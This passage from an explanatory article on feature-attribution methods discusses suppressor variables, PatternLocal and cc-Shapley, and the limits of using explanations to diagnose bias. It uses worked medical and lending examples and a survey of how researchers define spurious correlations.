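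Pattern, a method from 2014, measures the covariance between each feature and the model's output $f$. For the suppressor, this is

$$\text{Cov}(x_2, f) = w_1\,\text{Cov}(x_1, x_2) + w_2\,\text{Var}(x_2) = \alpha c s_1 s_2 - \alpha\,\frac{c s_1}{s_2}\,s_2^2 = 0.$$

In the example, the two terms are 0.356 and −0.356, so they cancel. The model has subtracted the noise that $x_2$ could predict, so its output no longer rises or falls with $x_2$. Two other methods, FIRM and M-plots, also give the suppressor a score of zero, because they compare the model's average output across inputs with different values of $x_2$, and that average is always the same here. All three methods use the correlations in the training data, but doing so doesn't guarantee a score of zero. The version of SHAP that accounts for correlation still gives $x_2$ a small score.

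In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) planted suppressors in 100 artificial data sets, each containing 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The label affected the upper left and lower left corners of the images, and a distractor unrelated to the label affected the upper left and upper right corners. A linear classifier could therefore use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left one. The researchers used AUC to measure how well each explanation method's scores separated pixels related to the label from the others.

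When the signal was strong enough for near-perfect classification, Pattern and FIRM came close to an AUC of 1, LIME and permutation importance stayed around 0.6, and SHAP was in between. Permutation importance gave the upper right corner more importance than the lower left one, which contained the signal without the distractor. But the classifier may have used the upper right corner, and this benchmark scores an explanation as wrong if it reports that use. The main dispute about suppressors is whether such an explanation should count as wrong.

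### A model that corrects for age

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give an example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Healthy blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need to know a patient's age to interpret a reading. With invented numbers, suppose that

$$\text{pressure} = 100 + 0.5 \cdot \text{age} + 20 \cdot \text{disease},$$

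where disease is 1 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones, and is equally common at every age. The model computes

$$\text{score} = \text{pressure} - 0.5 \cdot \text{age},$$

which is 120 for every ill patient and 100 for every healthy one.

Two patients, aged 30 and 70, both have a reading of 135. The younger scores 120 and is ill, while the older scores 100 and is healthy. If the average age is 50, the SHAP formula for independent features gives age a contribution of +10 for the younger patient and −10 for the older. This difference of 20 is as large as the effect of the disease, so an auditor might conclude that the model is biased against young people.

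Deleting the age column would make the model worse and less fair. A model given only blood pressure could not distinguish the healthy 70-year-old from the ill 30-year-old, and it would tend to misdiagnose older people. Baumann and colleagues found a similar effect in loan data when another column was mismeasured.

A model can use a patient's sex to adjust another measurement. If a blood marker has different normal levels in men and women, the model can subtract the normal level for the patient's sex. A doctor who sees that sex has a high importance score may wrongly infer that the disease is more common in one sex.

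### Whether attributions can diagnose bias

Haufe and colleagues conclude that popular attribution methods cannot reliably diagnose bias. They base this on a condition called the statistical association property. Let $e_j$ be the score that a method gives feature $x_j$, and let $y$ be the label. A method has the property if

$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \text{ and } y \text{ are statistically dependent}.$$

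Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP can give a high score to a suppressor, a feature that carries no information about the label by itself but helps the model remove irrelevant variation from another feature. People who use these methods to find bias usually assume that a highlighted feature does carry information about the label. If a hiring model has a non-zero weight on sex, it may be exploiting a link between sex and recorded job performance, or it may be removing the effect of sex from another feature, which can make its output independent of sex. The score alone does not show which.

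Haufe and colleagues extend the argument to models that people can read directly. The weights 0.70 and −0.71 are visible, but their meaning depends on the data. If the two features were independent, the same weights would mean the model combines two separate pieces of evidence. A common check on explanations removes a highlighted feature and measures the loss of accuracy. This does not help either, because removing $x_2$ makes the model less accurate, so $x_2$ still counts as important.

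One reply is that an attribution describes the model, not how features relate to the label. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines attribution narrowly, as dividing a single prediction among the input features. Wilming and colleagues distinguish features that influence a model from features that are related to the label. In the two-probe example, both features influence the model, but only $x_1$ is related to the label. On this view, a high score for $x_2$ correctly reflects its influence on the model.

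This reply is especially strong when the feature is a protected attribute. The model gives the two patients with a reading of 135 different diagnoses only because their ages differ. An auditor should know that even if there is a good medical reason for it, and an explanation that gave age a score of zero would hide this from them.

The disagreement partly comes from two meanings of "changing a patient's age". A counterfactual test replaces 30 with 70 in the age column and leaves the blood pressure reading at 135. The score falls from 120 to 100, so the model relies on age. If the patient actually aged 40 years, the reading would also rise by 20, and the score would stay at 120. Haufe and colleagues mean this second kind of change when they write that a model can be invariant to a suppressor.

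A counterfactual test can therefore confirm that a model relies on age, but not that the reliance is harmful. In this example, an auditor could learn more by comparing scores and error rates between age groups. At every age, healthy patients score 100 and ill patients score 120, so the correction disadvantages neither age group. However, the comparison requires correct diagnoses, which many auditors do not have.

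It is unclear how many false alarms suppressors cause in practice. Haufe and colleagues write that suppressors are widespread and give examples, but do not estimate how common they are. Clark and colleagues considered suppression as one possible reason attribution methods highlighted watermarks on pictures of cats and dogs. A translucent mark can hide part of an animal, so a network might use the mark to infer what is underneath. But the methods highlighted the mark about as strongly for networks trained without it, so suppression explains little of the effect. The mark's measured importance also fell substantially when the researchers reversed the coding so that bright areas had low values, which supports their view that the mark's visibility mattered most.

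### PatternLocal

A method that checks each feature's relation to the output separately can miss real bias. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, point out that two features can determine a label together even if neither is related to it alone. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of younger women, older women, younger men and older men as applicants. It rejects all the younger women and older men and approves everyone else. Half of each sex and half of each age group get a loan, so neither sex nor age covaries with the decision. Pattern therefore gives both a score of zero, although together they fully determine who gets a loan.

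Gjølbye and colleagues developed PatternLocal to handle such combinations. It explains one input at a time, in three steps:

1. Use LIME or a similar method to fit a simple linear model that imitates the classifier near the input.
2. Apply this linear model to real training examples, giving more weight to those that resemble the input.
3. Score each feature by how closely it rises and falls with the linear model's output across these examples.

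In one version of the method, the score for feature $x_j$ is

$$a_j = \frac{\text{Cov}(x_j, \tilde{y})}{\text{Var}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda},$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is the linear model's output and $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the result stable. The researchers use $\tilde{y}$ instead of the true label because they want to explain the classifier, not the task.

They illustrate the method with three features built from two signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a noise term $d$:

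$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d.$$

The label depends on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. The best classifier computes $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, which equals $s_1 s_2$, so it uses $x_3$ only to remove noise. Near any input, the weights of the linear model satisfy $w_1 - w_2 + w_3 = 0$. Ordinary methods report $w_3$, which is usually not zero. PatternLocal's score for $x_3$ is proportional to

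$$\text{Cov}(x_3, \tilde{y}) = \text{Var}(d)\,(w_1 - w_2 + w_3) = 0.$$

This result is exact when all training examples have equal weight. If only examples very close to the input have weight, the features hardly vary together, and PatternLocal's scores approach those of the linear model, including the unwanted score for $x_3$. In the researchers' simulation, the score for $x_3$ was almost zero.

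The researchers then tested the method on artificial 64-by-64-pixel images whose labels depended on simple block shapes against a noisy background. In some versions they smoothed the noise, so that background pixels could help a classifier remove noise from the shapes. PatternLocal was clearly better than the other methods when the label depended on a combination of two shapes. It was also better when the shapes could move and rotate, except when the background noise was smooth. In that case, simple edge detectors, which easily find the shapes' sharp outlines, matched or beat it.

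The results were less favourable on brain scans with artificial lesions, where the classifier had to distinguish compact lesions from irregular ones. The table gives two kinds of error. Distance is how far the importance would have to move to match the true lesions, as a share of the largest possible distance. The other columns show the share of importance that fell outside the lesions. The researchers calculated both for the whole map and for only the parts with importance above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1.

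| Method | Distance: whole map | Distance: top parts | Outside lesions: whole map | Outside lesions: top parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 97% | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 97% | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 89% | 54% |
| Edge detector (Laplace) | 0.131 | 0.185 | 96% | 100% |

PatternLocal did worse than integrated gradients and the edge detector over the whole map. When only the top parts of the map counted, it had the smallest distance of all nine methods. Integrated gradients still placed far more of its importance inside the lesions on average, though its results varied widely from scan to scan. Some of PatternLocal's error arises because it scores whole patches, which do not follow the outlines of the lesions.

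The researchers also chose each method's settings by comparing its explanations with the correct answers on separate validation pictures. An auditor of a real classifier has no such answers. PatternLocal probably benefited more from this tuning than several of its competitors, because it had four adjustable settings and they had none. It also requires training data similar to the input being explained, with the pictures aligned in roughly the same way. PatternLocal therefore suits standardised medical scans better than ordinary photographs, and auditors who receive only the finished model can't use it.

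Stefan Haufe co-authored all the studies of suppressors in this section, including the one that introduces PatternLocal. Anyone can check the derivations, but the benchmarks are based on his group's view that a correct explanation highlights only features related to the label.

### When the data cannot settle the question

Some methods use more than the data. Martin and Haufe describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Apart from random noise, the glucose reading is

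$$\text{glucose} = 85 + 0.4 \cdot \text{carbohydrates} + 40 \cdot \text{diabetes},$$

with carbohydrates in grams. A reading of 125 is what one would expect from a patient with diabetes who skipped breakfast, or from a patient without diabetes who ate 100 grams of carbohydrates. A large breakfast therefore makes diabetes less likely for a given reading, and Shapley values show carbohydrates as evidence against diabetes. Someone could misread this as a sign that a large breakfast protects against the disease.

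Martin and Haufe's method, cc-Shapley, avoids this by calculating what would happen if someone set the glucose level directly instead of observing it. Carbohydrates then get a score of zero. But the calculation requires a diagram of what causes what, which they note generally cannot be drawn from observations alone.

A loan example shows how strict this limit is. Suppose a bank's records show that 70% of borrowers in group A repaid their loans, compared with 50% in group B. There are at least two possible explanations. The records may be accurate, with group B really repaying less often. Or both groups may repay 70% of the time, but the bank records 2 in 7 of group B's repayments as defaults, which leaves

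$$0.70 \times \tfrac{5}{7} = 0.50.$$

For 1,000 borrowers in group B, the two possibilities look like this:

| | Accurate records | Faulty records |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who repaid | 500 | 700 |
| Repayments recorded as defaults | 0 | 200 |
| Recorded repayments | 500 | 500 |
| Recorded defaults | 500 | 500 |

The bank's table contains only the recorded figures, which are the same whether the records are accurate or 2 in 7 of group B's repayments are misrecorded. Adding more columns would not help the bank tell these cases apart. If 60% of group B's homeowners have a recorded repayment, the true figure could be 60% with accurate records, or 84% with 2 in 7 repayments misrecorded. The same reasoning applies to any other subgroup whose recorded repayment rate is at most 5 in 7.

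In both cases, the same training procedure would therefore produce the same model, and any given explanation method would produce the same scores. If the model gives members of group B a lower score, the lower score reflects a real difference in repayment when the records are accurate and the bank's mistakes when they are faulty. Pattern and PatternLocal cannot distinguish the two cases, because group membership is related to the recorded label in both. Any measure of label bias that uses only the table, including the one Ceccon and colleagues proposed, has the same problem, so it can work only if its assumptions about the errors are correct.

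Unlike an experimenter who plants label bias, a bank does not have the true outcomes. It would need information from outside the table, and there are several ways to get it:

- **Audited labels.** The bank could check a random sample of group B's recorded defaults against independent evidence, such as the borrowers' account statements. If the records are faulty in the way described, 40% of these defaults are really repayments. A sample of ten would then contain at least one such error 99.4% of the time.
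- **Knowledge of how the data arose.** Staff might know that one branch failed to register some payments, or that the bank used a stricter definition of default for certain loans. Documentation can also reveal such problems, as with the household incomes in the Adult census data.
- **New outcomes.** The bank could make new loans to members of both groups and record repayments with a reliable system. Among 100 new borrowers from group B, it should expect about 50 repayments if the old records were accurate and about 70 if they were faulty. Using the old system again would only repeat any errors.

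Collecting new outcomes takes time, and the bank would have to lend to some people its model would reject. Even if the records are accurate, whether a lender should base decisions on group membership is a separate question.

### How researchers decide what counts as spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) examined 287 papers to see what machine-learning researchers mean by the term. Only 12 papers used causation to decide whether a correlation was spurious. Bell and Wang sorted the other reasons for calling a correlation spurious into four groups, and a paper could give more than one.

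| Reason for calling a correlation spurious | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It does not hold in new data | 126 | 44% |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It is socially or ethically harmful | 80 | 28% |
| A person would not use it for the task | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

These reasons often agree. A hospital's marker on an X-ray is irrelevant to the disease, and a doctor would not use it for a diagnosis. A model that relies on it may fail at other hospitals and harm patients. In other cases, they conflict. Online abuse often targets minority groups, so the link between toxic comments and the names of these groups is likely to hold in new data. But a classifier that uses this link will also flag harmless comments that mention the groups.

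The causal definition can also exclude useful features. The height of the tides and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon, so the correlation between them is spurious in the statistical sense. But the correlation is stable, so someone could use the brightness of the night to predict the tides. Correcting for age in the blood pressure example is useful too, although age does not cause the disease. Doctors can make the same correction, and it will work for new patients as long as their blood pressure changes with age in the same way.

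Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation counts as spurious depends on what developers and users want the model to do. They argue that researchers should state more explicitly why they consider a correlation spurious, because each reason requires a different test. For example, researchers who object that a correlation will not hold in new data rarely specify which new data they mean. In the loan example, the result would depend on which data were used. If the bank keeps misrecording group B's repayments, the link between group B and default will also hold in its future records, so a test on those records would not reveal that the link is false.
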